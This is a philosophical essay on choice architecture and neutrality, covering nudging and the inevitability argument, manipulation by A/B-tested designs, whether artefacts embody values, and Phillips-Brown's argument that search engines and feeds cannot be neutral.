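*The Cafeteria*, the introduction to Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*, describes an invented character, Carolyn, who runs the food service for hundreds of schools. She has dozens of cafeterias display the same food in different ways, and finds that this can raise or lower consumption of many items by as much as 25%. She can't avoid choosing an arrangement, because the food has to go somewhere. Her friends suggest five options. She could arrange the food to make pupils best off, put it in random order, try to get pupils to pick what they would choose on their own, favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit.

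Philosophers call this reasoning the inevitability argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who offers options has to arrange them in some way.
2. Every arrangement influences what people choose.
3. So nobody who offers options can avoid influencing what people choose.
4. It makes no sense to object to something that nobody can avoid.
5. So the fact that an arrangement influences people is not, by itself, an objection to it.

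Thaler and Sunstein then conclude that designers should arrange options to make people better off. In his 2008 talk *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler said, "It's impossible not to meddle," so "let's meddle in a good way." This conclusion needs an extra premise about what designers ought to aim for.

Sunstein has argued several times that nudging is unavoidable. In *Misconceptions about nudges* (2018), he calls it "literally pointless" to tell a government not to nudge, because even a state that only enforces contracts has to set default rules for them. He accepts that some nudging is optional, such as campaigns against smoking. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1* (2025), he adds that nature and the weather nudge people too. If so, nudging is unavoidable, but the word no longer refers specifically to what designers do.

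The claim that every arrangement influences choice is probably too strong, since labels and other information nudges had a corrected average effect of about zero. The argument that designers can't be neutral can still hold if influence is common enough that they can't count on avoiding it.

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, point out that supporters of the inevitability argument have called several different things inevitable. Paternalism is avoidable, because Carolyn, who arranges the food in a cafeteria, could simply maximise profit. Nudging is avoidable too, because she could put the desserts where they took real effort to reach. Some influence from the surroundings is unavoidable, but critics of nudging already accept that.

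### Random order and active choice

A designer who wants to be neutral could randomise the order of the options. Suppose a cafeteria serves ten dishes, and one diner in five takes whatever comes first. With a fixed order, the top dish gains 20% of diners from its position. With a new random order for each diner, every dish gains 2%. Randomising favours no dish over another, but a fifth of the diners still eat whatever comes first. If seven of the ten dishes are desserts, 14% of diners will get a dessert because it came first, so the result also depends on what the kitchen decided to cook.

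Thaler and Sunstein agree that a random order is neutral "in one sense". They object that if each school drew its own order, pupils at some schools would eat less healthily than pupils at others, when Carolyn could have helped most of them. Ivanković and Moles doubt that randomising makes sense in some cases. A doctor can't easily randomise how she describes a treatment, and it is hard to imagine a random layout for a park. Full randomisation also means accepting layouts that are known to be harmful. Ivanković and Moles ask why a designer who rules those out first shouldn't also rule out the ones that do nobody any good.

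A neutral order is hard to justify in a school cafeteria, where some results are clearly better than others. It is easier to justify on a ballot paper, because election officials should have no view about who wins, so a random order of names suits their job. A social network that wants to stay out of politics might see itself in the same position when it ranks candidates' posts, though not when it ranks a scam against a news report.

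Another way to avoid favouring an option is to have no default and make people choose. Thaler and Sunstein recommended this for organ donation, with officials asking people who collect a driving licence whether they want to be donors. Many people seem to agree. Sunstein describes a survey by Hagman and colleagues of 952 people in Sweden and the United States. Only 42.9% of the Americans accepted a default that registers people as organ donors, and 45.7% accepted one that adds a carbon charge to the price of a flight, though most Swedes accepted both. But about three-quarters of the Americans accepted a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Sunstein's explanation is that people object when a designer uses their inertia to commit them to something costly or morally sensitive.

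Sunstein notes that active choice can itself be paternalistic when it forces a decision on people who would rather not make one. He suggests weighing the burden of making the decision against the harm from mistakes a default would cause. An app could reasonably ask new users once whether they want an algorithmic or a chronological feed, but it couldn't ask them to choose among thousands of posts every time they opened it. Even with the single question, the designer has to choose the wording and which answer comes first, and both can influence what users pick.

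Carolyn's last option for being neutral is to copy what pupils would choose "on their own". This is close to the companies' claim that they only give people what they want. Thaler and Sunstein reply that her experiments show pupils' choices depend on the display, so there may be no choice they would make without one. That reply is strongest for pupils with weak preferences. A child with a nut allergy will avoid the peanut biscuits wherever they are, and Carolyn can respect that preference without working out what every pupil would choose on their own.

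### Accidental influence and deliberate steering

Even if no layout is neutral, a designer can still choose not to steer people. An employer might pay staff every two weeks only because this suits the payroll department. Thaler and Sunstein say that people on this schedule save more than people paid monthly, because twice a year they get three pay cheques in one month. The schedule influences the staff, but the employer isn't trying to make them save.

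For some critics, what matters most is whether an influence is deliberate. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted in Schmidt's *The Power to Nudge* (2017), accept that accidental influences can distort a decision as much as deliberate ones, but add that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". A fallen tree may send walkers past a café as reliably as a fence the café's owner put up, but only the fence gives the owner power over where they walk.

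Schmidt calls this kind of power alien control. One person has alien control over another if they can influence that person's life in a way that the person does not control, even if they never do so. Interference that the person does control doesn't count. In an example Schmidt takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, someone who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to his sweet cupboard, and can get it back at a day's notice. The partner restricts him, but on terms he chose. By this standard, a viewer who sets an app to stop after two episodes controls the interruption, but a viewer doesn't control a countdown that the company shortens overnight.

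Hausman and Welch object to deliberate steering, not to influence in general. If they are right, the argument that influence is inevitable does not justify steering, which designers can often avoid.

Pedersen's *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (2022) replies that designers will contribute to people's choices whatever they do, so they may consider what they are contributing to. Pedersen thinks that in doing so they often act within their own legitimate sphere of control and do not replace anyone's judgement with theirs. A host who leaves cigarettes off the dinner table, for example, is deciding what to offer, and her guests can still smoke their own. The reply is more persuasive for the host than for a platform that tests thousands of arrangements to find the one that most changes what its users do.

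### When a designer can predict every result

Ivanković and Moles reply to Hausman and Welch that controlling someone's behaviour requires being able to predict the effects of a change as well as make it. A manager who can move the food but has no idea what that will do doesn't control what people eat. But if she can predict what they will eat under every available layout, including the present one, she has that control whichever layout she picks.

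To show this, they demote Carolyn to manager of a single cafeteria. A customer recognises her layout from a magazine article and complains that she is manipulating him. She answers that she can predict fairly well what people will eat under any layout, so she can't choose one without knowing where it will steer them. The customer gathers supporters and gets her sacked. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, happen to put the food back in almost the same order. Her replacement, James, knows as much as Carolyn did. He sees what the layout does and happily leaves it alone.

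James has done nothing, but his customers face the same food as Carolyn's, and he knows the same facts she did and could change the layout at any time. Ivanković and Moles conclude that leaving the layout alone is as much a choice for him as rearranging it was for her. Customers have no grounds to complain about either manager merely for choosing a layout with predictable effects, though they can still object to what the layout promotes.

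They judge a third manager, Naïve Bill, differently. After a week of training, Bill knows the effect of only one arrangement, and he tries it out on his customers. The complaint that he is steering them stands, because he could have left the cafeteria as it was without knowing how that would affect their choices. The expert escapes that complaint, but she has to answer for more of the results because she can foresee more of them.

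A manager might choose a layout because it looks tidy, while knowing that it will sell more cake. Ivanković and Moles think that once the effect is reasonably certain, it matters much less whether she intended it or only foresaw it. They imagine a manager who prominently displays food with added iron. This would benefit most customers but could seriously harm people with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the body. She would be accountable for that harm even though she never wanted it.

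They also cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people often judged a foreseen harm as intended but usually did not judge a foreseen benefit that way. The experiments are weak support because they show how people judge such cases, not whether those judgments are correct.

A designer's intention still helps predict what they will do next. Suppose customers get used to the layout and it no longer increases cake sales. A manager who only foresaw the extra sales has no reason to change the layout, but one who wanted them will move the cake again. This difference matters if the worry is about power that people can't control, even though a single visit to the cafeteria would not reveal it.

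Ivanković and Moles limit their conclusion to cases where a designer can make fairly reliable predictions about a group, such as defaults and cafeteria displays. They concede that an organisation could sometimes avoid their conclusion by randomising, or by keeping behavioural experts out of design jobs, although they think this would usually be undesirable. Within those limits, on their argument, Carolyn may consider the effects of how she arranges the food, but the argument does not establish whether she should aim for health, low prices or profit.

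### Companies that test every change

A company that runs an A/B test learns how the versions it compared affect what users do. Before the video service in the earlier example tested its autoplay countdown, it used ten seconds because someone had picked a round number. The test showed that a shorter countdown keeps slightly more people watching. If the service keeps the ten-second countdown now, it is deciding that 3,000 fewer viewers in every million will start another episode.

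By Ivanković and Moles's reasoning, viewers can't object to a countdown merely because the company chose it knowing its effect. But if the company keeps a feature that it knows people struggle to resist, it can't excuse itself by saying that it only left the product as it was.

The test itself is harder to defend in this way. Until the results come in, the product team is more like Bill than Carolyn, because it has a hunch about one change and could have left the countdown alone. A company that experiments all the time produces the knowledge that makes its control unavoidable, as Carolyn did in Thaler and Sunstein's story when she ran the experiments that gave her power over what pupils ate. But never testing may be no better for users, since the company would still have to release some design and might not discover that it was doing harm.

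The test also did not measure how many viewers regret the extra episode the next morning. If the company were responsible only for effects it could already predict, it could avoid responsibility for lost sleep by never asking about it. A fairer rule would hold it responsible for any effect it had reason to suspect and could have checked cheaply. A company that can run a randomised test on a million viewers can usually afford to survey a few thousand of them.

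### Whether the argument covers a company's profits

The inevitability argument applies to companies insofar as they also have to arrange options somehow. A private shop has to put something at eye level, just as a school does. Thaler's advice to "meddle in a good way" is harder to apply to companies, because it is addressed to someone who wants to do good. Ivanković and Moles's version has no preferred direction, so it is as compatible with designing for profit as with designing for health, and choosing between them requires other arguments.

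Thaler and Sunstein dismiss the bribes at once, but admit that maximising profit has some appeal. They doubt that Carolyn should maximise profit if children's health would suffer, "especially since she works for the school district". A private caterer doesn't have that particular duty. Sunstein wrote in 2018 that private actors sometimes have a strong interest in exploiting people's biases, and gave the marketing of cigarettes, mortgages and credit cards as examples.

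Schmidt also argues that companies are in a worse position than governments because they rarely explain why they chose one design over another and answer mainly to shareholders. A company may say that automatic renewal is for its customers' convenience when it is counting on them to forget to cancel. A government can propose its nudges openly, publish the evidence and let voters and courts challenge them. Schmidt thinks nudging under those conditions is not alien control. He therefore wants governments to nudge more, to limit or counteract what companies do.

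Schmidt gives three reasons why customers' ability to leave, which defenders of markets would cite in response, is a poor form of control. First, a customer who leaves doesn't tell the company which design drove her away, so it may respond with more aggressive marketing. Second, she may not know that she was nudged. Third, a nudge that works increases sales, so the company takes its success as a reason to keep it. The third reason applies directly to a product team that tests designs by how many people come back.

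Schmidt's comparison somewhat favors public nudging, because he compares public nudging "done right" with how companies usually behave. Real governments can be secretive, and voters seldom base their votes on how a tax letter is designed. He acknowledges that some private nudges help people. For example, some gyms nudge members to exercise more, although gyms also rely on customers' optimism about how often they will exercise to lock them into contracts.

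The gym example suggests that it is more useful to ask whether a company earns more when its customers choose well or badly than to ask whether the designer makes a profit. A navigation app that gets drivers home sooner will probably keep them as users. A forgotten subscription earns money only until the customer notices it. An ad-funded feed can be in either position, because an hour that a user enjoyed may bring in the same revenue as one she regrets.

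Sunstein (2025) says in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* that a nudge is less likely to face a convincing ethical objection when it has legitimate ends, is fully transparent and is open to public scrutiny. Profit can be a legitimate end. But if a company keeps its test results private, outsiders can't examine what it knew about a design's effects when it chose that design.

### Two accounts of manipulation

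Carolyn's unhappy customer accused her of manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Their related paper, *Online Manipulation* (2018), summarises manipulation as "hidden influence". A shop's fake countdown is a clear case, because it exploits the fear of missing out and works only while shoppers believe it.

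It is less clear what has to be hidden for a nudge to be covert. Sunstein notes that diners in a redesigned cafeteria can see where the fruit is, although they may not know why it is there. Hardly any nudge is covert if people only have to see the object, but a great many are if people also have to know the designer's purpose. Sunstein cites evidence that telling people about a default generally does not weaken its effect, which suggests that defaults don't depend on secrecy as the fake countdown does. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he defines manipulation more broadly, as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, so it can take forms other than trickery.

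The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks that a manipulator chooses a way of influencing someone because it will work, without caring whether it helps that person see the reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. On this view, manipulation can be completely open. A man who sobs until his friend lends him money may be hiding nothing, but he is manipulating her if he would have used flattery or threats just as readily.

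The two accounts lead to different verdicts on a designer who says that she only optimised a number. Suppose she chose the short countdown because it scored higher in the test, without thinking about why. Under Susser and colleagues' definition she has a reasonable defence, because the countdown is visible, she had no particular weakness in mind, and "targeting" normally implies an aim. The defence gets weaker if the software learns to show the short countdown late at night, when tired viewers are least likely to stop it. Once she has read about this pattern in the report and kept the feature, she is knowingly exploiting their tiredness, even if she would describe it as following the data.

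On Klenk's account, her defence comes close to admitting manipulation. She chose the countdown for its effect and did not consider whether it gave viewers any reason to watch another episode. A notice in the app explaining the test would not change that judgement. Nor does the judgement depend on whether software can have intentions, because the people who chose the metric and released whatever raised it were the ones who were indifferent.

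Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation. Government nudge units also test letters and keep the ones that get the most people to pay their taxes or attend an appointment. If choosing by results is enough for manipulation, they manipulate people too. A nudge unit could answer that it tests only letters that are accurate and give people a relevant reason to act, and then picks the most effective. It considers reasons when it decides what to test, though not when it compares the results. A product team could adopt the same rule, but it would have to drop any design that worked only because people failed to stop it.

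In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous, and can't infer it from the definition. The short countdown might be manipulative and still change what only three viewers in a thousand do, so calling it manipulative doesn't establish how much harm it does. The service could tell some viewers how it chose the countdown and offer them a switch to turn it off. If many used the switch, that would be evidence that the countdown had been bypassing their judgement. If few did, the others might be content with the countdown, or they might not have bothered to change the setting, which is how defaults work.

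## Whether a technology or a ranking algorithm can be free of values

A company accused of steering people can say that its software is only a tool, neither good nor bad until someone uses it. It can also say that its software ranks by relevance or interest alone, so nobody's values affect the order. Philosophers have mostly debated the first defence with guns, knives and bridges in mind. Phillips-Brown examines the second, starting with search engines.

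### Pitt's argument that artefacts are neutral

The neutrality thesis is popular outside philosophy. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that GPS "was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas". If one system can do both, it seems natural to judge each use rather than the system itself. But few philosophers have defended the thesis at length. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, in a 2014 article that takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill".

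Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, where the endorsement motivates them to act. The argument has two premises:

1. An artefact can embody a value only if people can identify that value empirically from the artefact.
2. Nobody can identify values in artefacts this way.

If both are true, artefacts do not embody values. Pitt supports the second premise by imagining the drawings for a road bridge. They give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in them marks one number as a human value and the other as ordinary engineering. Pitt finds no values in the finished bridge either. He sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks about the supposed values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

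People also disagree about what an object stands for. Pitt's example is the football stadium at Virginia Tech, an American university. The university's president may see it as a symbol of prestige, and a player may see it as a step towards a professional career. Pitt asks whose value the stadium embodies, if it embodies one.

Pitt concedes that a concrete ceiling in a sense reflects its engineers' values, since they have to weigh safety against cost. But Pitt thinks this point is trivial, because every human decision involves values. Pitt also suspects that people who say machines have values want to blame something other than themselves.

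### Winner's bridges

The best-known case against neutrality is Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). It describes about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, when buses were twelve feet tall. They were built for Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who usually travelled by public transport, away from the park at Jones Beach. On this account the height of the bridges was enough to exclude people, which anyone who judged the bridges only by how drivers used them would miss.

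Winner thought a design could harm people without anyone intending it to. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody had plotted this, and Winner's explanation is that agricultural research had favoured large farms for decades, so a machine that suited them was the likely result.

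Historians have disputed the bridge story. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that it rests on two interviews Caro conducted decades after Moses began building. Parkways across the United States banned buses and other commercial vehicles anyway, with one apparent exception near Washington. People could also reach the Long Island beaches by ordinary roads. Civil engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been expensive and brought little benefit.

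Later measurements gave Caro's story some support. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, the historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time, and found Moses's substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives their average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. But a City Journal article notes that a bus company published a schedule for daily services to Jones Beach in 1937, and that low bridges do not prove a racial motive. The measurements weaken the claim that Moses built as everyone else did, but his reasons remain uncertain.

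The philosophical argument depends less on this history than one might expect. Heyndels points out that the neutrality thesis, in its usual strong form, claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values. One possible counterexample would refute it, even if nobody had ever built the artefact. Critics can also accept that many artefacts are neutral, because they only have to deny that all of them must be. However, an imaginary racist bridge is a counterexample only if the racism is in the bridge. Even if Moses had admitted a racist motive, Pitt would still attribute the racism to him rather than to the bridge.

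### Designs, affordances and functions

To answer Pitt, critics have to say what it takes for a value to be in an object. In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) set two conditions for an artefact to embody a value. People must have designed it for that value, and, because of that design, using it must tend to serve the value. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers designed it to prevent floods and it does prevent them. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

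Michael Klenk objects that this makes embodied values hard to discover, since designers' intentions are often hidden, and that it does not allow the values to change later. Klenk looks instead at affordances, the actions an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances. If we have reason to value those actions, the artefact embodies a value. This approach suits software well, because an A/B test measures what a design makes more likely, and an outsider could read the result without knowing the product team's intentions. The philosopher David Morrow makes a related argument, summarised by the think tank IEET, that technologies are not always neutral because they make some options easier or harder to choose.

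An object's affordances depend partly on its surroundings. A low bridge keeps poor people from a beach only where poor people travel by bus, so a defender of neutrality could say that the value belongs to the whole situation rather than to the bridge. Klenk can accept this and still reply that a higher bridge in the same situation would have let the buses through.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, tries to give Pitt the empirical evidence. Under his test, an artefact embodies a value if a function that serves the value requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. His best example is the high bars that divide some city benches into single seats and stop homeless people from sleeping on them. The test is strict because another justification is often available. A council could say, for example, that the bars help elderly people to stand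 up. Miller assumes for the sake of argument that Winner's story about the Long Island bridges is true, but if Joerges is right about the cost of higher bridges and the ban on buses, the bridges do not meet the test either.

Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that objects last. An official can repeal a rule in a day, but a bridge keeps blocking buses long after its builder has died and public opinion has changed. Durability is a good reason to treat bridges differently from other decisions, but it applies less well to a ranking score, since X's staff appear to keep adjusting the weights. A feed's more durable effects may be outside its code, for instance in the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on.

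Heyndels thinks that Miller's examples won't persuade Pitt, who can always reply that the metal and paint are the same whatever people read into them. Heyndels rejects that reply because it assumes an artefact is only a physical object. A list of a hammer's weights and measurements leaves out what a hammer is for, and without that nobody could call it a good hammer or a broken one. Researchers routinely identify functions, even though functions can't be weighed. Historians work out why somebody built a thing, and anthropologists study objects such as totem poles, which can strengthen a group's identity even if none of its members intended or noticed this.

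Heyndels argues that if people can identify an artefact's functions, they can also identify the values those functions serve. Not everyone has to be able to see the evidence. A programmer might be able to tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, even if someone who can't program could not. Heyndels also counts the purposes of later users, so the values an artefact embodies can change. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not mean dynamite for killing people, but that use became part of the reason people kept making it.

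Heyndels extends the argument to harmful functions that nobody intended. In a 2009 video, an HP camera was called racist because it tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels would say that such a camera goes against fairness because it contributes to a wider pattern of inequality. This is the weaker half of the account. Heyndels admits that, in this broad sense of "function", a water bottle has the function of contributing to the global economy. Nearly every product must also contribute to inequality in some way, and if all of them therefore embody unfairness, Pitt's complaint about triviality applies again. The camera is a convincing example because its fault is specific and the makers could have found it by testing the camera on more people.

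Of these replies, Heyndels's is the most damaging to Pitt's argument, because it removes the reason for expecting a value to have a weight or a colour. A defender of Pitt can still say that functions exist only because people have purposes, so the values are ultimately in people. Heyndels agrees that embodied values come from people, whether from their intentions or from a culpable failure to notice inequality, so the remaining disagreement is partly about what "embody" means.

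Miller gives practical reasons for looking further into whether technology is neutral. Albert Speer, the Nazi armaments minister, wrote that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their tasks, and that the seeming neutrality of technology left them without scruples. His account shows that the neutrality thesis can be useful to someone who wants engineers to stop asking questions, though it does not show that the thesis is false.

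Even if Pitt is right, the thesis does little to protect a social network from blame. A gun dealer can say that the buyer chose to fire, but a company that runs its own ranking algorithm is itself a user of that algorithm, and the thesis still allows people to judge what users do. Pitt wanted people to blame whoever operates a machine instead of the machine, and here that would include the company. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) approach social media from Winner's side, extending his analysis from Moses's bridges to the algorithms that arrange feeds.

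### Neutrality relative to an aim

In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown counts a system as neutral only if no value outside its aim plays a role in its results. A tour guide whose job is to show visitors the local sights is not neutral if she keeps taking them to shops that pay her a commission. A photocopier that refuses to copy banknotes is not neutral either, because its aim is to copy and the refusal protects the currency. "Neutral" is not meant as praise, since few people would want the photocopier to copy banknotes. The paper does not address whether algorithms in general embody values.

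The aim here is the one a technology has because of the kind of thing it is, whatever else its owner wants from it. Phillips-Brown takes this from the philosopher Jessie Munton, who notes that all the major search engines are run for profit but that making a profit is not part of a search engine's task. That task is to return relevant results, so a search engine is neutral only if nothing but relevance affects the order of its pages. Sundar Pichai told Congress something close to this about Google.

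Relevance has several dimensions, however. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane", and either of two pages could be ranked first. One is long and explains how hurricanes form, describes an unremarkable storm called Hortense and ends with forest fires. The other is short and covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The first page is more informative, but the second is about a more salient storm, meaning one that people discuss more, and tornadoes are more similar to hurricanes than forest fires are.

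Judging which page is more relevant overall requires deciding how much each dimension counts. Phillips-Brown argues that no weighting is privileged, so the pages are incomparable, meaning that neither is more relevant and they are not equally relevant. The search engine still has to put one first. Relevance cannot settle the order, so some other value has to, which makes a neutral search engine impossible. Ranking scores based on engagement have the same problem, as in the earlier example of two posts that changed places when a comment counted for more.

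An engineer might choose weights for convenience rather than relevance, setting every weight to 1 because that is the easiest number to type. That choice still reflects a value, because convenience counts as one in the broad sense of "value" used in this debate.

### The searcher's purpose and the toss of a coin

One objection is that the searcher's purpose decides how much each dimension counts. Phillips-Brown gives the example of a priest who asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks in particular. If the two men typed the same question into a search engine, different pages would be relevant to each, and a good engine would take account of that.

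Phillips-Brown accepts that some purposes fully determine the weighting. But a child who looks up hurricanes out of curiosity has no particular fact in mind, so her purpose does not determine whether a famous storm matters more than a detailed explanation. The argument requires only that some searches be like hers. An engineer could ask the child more questions, but she might not have answers until she had seen some pages.

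Another objection is that the software could choose at random when relevance doesn't determine what to show. Phillips-Brown replies with the example of a newspaper that has room for one interview before an election in which two Democrats and four Republicans are running.

| Method | Each Democrat | Each Republican | Chance of a Democrat | Chance of a Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw among the six candidates | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
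| Draw a party, then a candidate | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first method treats the candidates equally and the second treats the parties equally. No draw can do both, so the editor has to choose between them before the draw. A random draw is neutral in the sense that the editor can't have picked a friend, as it was with the names on a ballot paper, but the result still depends on which method the editor chose.

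### If every pair of pages is comparable

Some philosophers reject the idea that having several dimensions makes things incomparable. Phillips-Brown cites *The case for comparability* (2023), in which Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl contest this idea.

The usual argument for incomparability starts from a small improvement. Adding one useful sentence to the long hurricane page makes it slightly more relevant, but it still does not seem clearly more relevant than the short page. If the two pages had been equal, the extra sentence should have put the long one ahead. So it seems that they were not equal and neither was better.

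Someone who believes in comparability can answer that this shows only that our judgements are vague. On this view, either one page is more relevant or the two are equally relevant, but we can't tell which. That would be a serious problem for Phillips-Brown's conclusion, because if every pair of pages has a correct order, a search engine that always found it would be neutral, apart from exact ties. Phillips-Brown needs only some pairs to be incomparable, so the critic has to show that none are, which a general argument for comparability would do.

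Even if Google's engineers won this argument, they would know only that a correct weighting existed, not what it was, and they would still have to release a search engine. If they chose the weights that brought in the most advertising, a value other than relevance would have decided the order of results. They could instead honestly estimate the correct weighting, and any errors would then be errors about relevance, so neutrality would be possible in theory. But nobody could check the estimate against the right answer, so outsiders would struggle to tell an honest estimate from a convenient one, and a company's claim to be neutral would be almost impossible to verify.

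### Overriding an aim and supplementing it

Some pairs of pages are easy to compare. For someone who searches for LeBron James, pages about the basketball player are more relevant than the philosopher Phillips-Brown's professional website on every dimension of relevance. A search engine that put the philosopher's website first would override relevance, which means ranking a less relevant page above a more relevant one for the sake of another value. When two pages are incomparable in relevance and the search engine uses another value to rank them, that value supplements relevance.

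Phillips-Brown's argument implies that a ranking has to supplement relevance with other values, but not that those values have to override relevance. Companies therefore can't use it to dismiss every complaint of bias as naive. In 2006 the British price-comparison site Foundem fell from Google's top three results to positions in the seventies after a change to the algorithm, while staying near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft. The EU later fined Google €2.42 billion for unfairly favouring its own shopping service. Google could not have defended itself by saying that all rankings involve outside values, because it was accused of putting less relevant pages first, which it could have stopped doing.

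Overriding relevance is sometimes right. A search engine should refuse to return images of child abuse, even though some searchers are looking for them. Supplementing relevance with an outside value can also be right or wrong. Suppose some pages about suicide methods are incomparable in relevance with pages that try to dissuade the reader. An operator who puts the dissuading pages first is nudging people to stay alive. Some outside value had to decide the order, so a critic would have to explain why it should not have been this one.

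### The party that nobody has heard of

The neutrality described so far is global, because it excludes outside values of every kind. A company can instead claim only local neutrality, which excludes one kind, such as political values. Phillips-Brown agrees that local neutrality is possible. A search company is politically neutral in this sense if nobody there tries to help or hurt any party and no party's fortunes influence the ranking rules.

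A party can still lose out when a search engine gives salience a lot of weight. Phillips-Brown imagines a small P Party that struggles to be noticed. Few people discuss it, so pages about it rank low, and the low ranking then keeps people from discussing it. Pages about another party, the Q Party, rank low because they are less relevant however the dimensions are weighted.

Each party in the table has one page, scored out of ten for informativeness and salience. The last two columns show each page's weighted average when salience counts for 20% and for 60%.

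| Page about | Informativeness | Salience | Score at 20% | Score at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large party | 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| The P Party | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| The Q Party | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The P Party's page comes first if salience counts for less than 40% and second if it counts for more. The Q Party's page comes last at every weighting. Phillips-Brown concludes that the P Party has some standing to complain, because the company could just as well have chosen weights that did not disadvantage it. The Q Party has no such complaint against a system that aims at relevance. Small businesses such as Foundem can be in the P Party's position too, since they are usually less salient than large ones.

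Phillips-Brown compares this with a distinction that the political philosopher Alan Patten drew in a 2011 paper on liberal neutrality. Many liberals think a state should be neutral among its citizens' ideas of a good life. A state has neutrality of aim if it does not set out to favour one of those ideas, and neutrality of effects if its policies do not help one more than another. For example, a law might close shops on Sundays so that shop workers can rest on the same day as their friends. The legislators may have no religious aim, but the law suits people who worship on Sunday better than those who worship on Saturday.

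Local neutrality, in Phillips-Brown's sense, resembles neutrality of aim, while the P Party's complaint is about effects. The executives' statements differ in the same way, since Pichai made a claim about aims and Elon Musk proposed a test of effects.

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023. Nobody has shown that anyone at the company intended this, so X may have been neutral in its aims but not in its effects. To remove the tilt, staff would have had to measure the politics of posts and adjust the ranking until neither side gained. X would then have been ranking posts partly for political balance, giving up neutral aims to get closer to neutral effects. A company that promises political neutrality without saying which kind it means may be promising two things that conflict.

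### A feed that shows what interests you

Facebook said in 2016 that it aimed to show people what they are most interested in. This aim has the same structure as a search engine's. US judges have discussed YouTube's recommendations in similar terms. By this definition, Facebook's feed is neutral only if nothing except users' interests affects the order of the posts.

Interest also has more than one dimension. Suppose the woman who watches sailing videos opens her feed, and the software can put one of three posts at the top. The first is a clip of a yacht capsizing, which she would certainly watch. The second is a long lesson on reading tide tables, which she would use for years. The third is a notice that her local harbour may close, which would upset her, though she would regret missing it. Any of these could count as the most interesting, and the aim of interesting her doesn't determine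 whether gripping her matters more than teaching or warning her.

A user's purpose is less helpful for choosing what to show in a feed than in search results. The child who typed "hurricane" had at least named a subject, whereas someone who opens a feed has usually asked for nothing in particular. Phillips-Brown's argument is therefore stronger for feeds than for the search engines it was designed for. If recommendations also change what interests the user over time, the aim of showing her what interests her does not determine whether the software should follow her past, present or future interests.

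The purpose of a feed is also less obvious than that of a search engine. A search engine has to consider relevance, but a social network can reasonably aim to entertain people, inform them and keep them in touch with friends. Phillips-Brown points out that combining aims leaves further choices open. A score meant to help judges decide whom to detain before trial may have to combine the risk that a defendant will commit a crime with the risk that he will fail to appear in court. When one defendant is worse on the first and another on the second, neither aim determines how to combine them. Facebook's staff faced a similar choice in 2018, when they weighed closeness to friends and family against engagement.

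A company could avoid the gaps by adopting an aim with only one dimension, such as total viewing time. A feed that ranked purely by predicted viewing time would be neutral relative to that aim, except in how it broke ties. The planning system in the ten-round example, which taught its user to like outrage, would also be neutral relative to the aim of getting clicks. Phillips-Brown would probably reply that a company can't choose a system's aim this freely. Either way, this sort of neutrality gives users no reason to be pleased.

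The distinction between overriding and supplementing also applies to feeds. When Facebook temporarily demoted the *New York Post* story in 2020, it overrode the interests of people who would have wanted to read it, for the sake of accuracy. It is harder to say whether X overrides users' interests when it lowers the scores of posts from accounts they don't follow. If users enjoy such posts less than the model predicts, the reduction corrects an error and serves their interests. If they enjoy the posts as much as predicted, it serves some other value, such as loyalty to the accounts they chose to follow.

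### A false ideal and a faulty shield

Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is a "false ideal and faulty shield". It is a false ideal because it is neither good nor bad in itself, as the examples of the photocopier and the search engine that blocks images of child abuse show. Claiming neutrality also fails to defend a company accused of wrongdoing, because neutrality is either impossible or would not make the company's conduct right.

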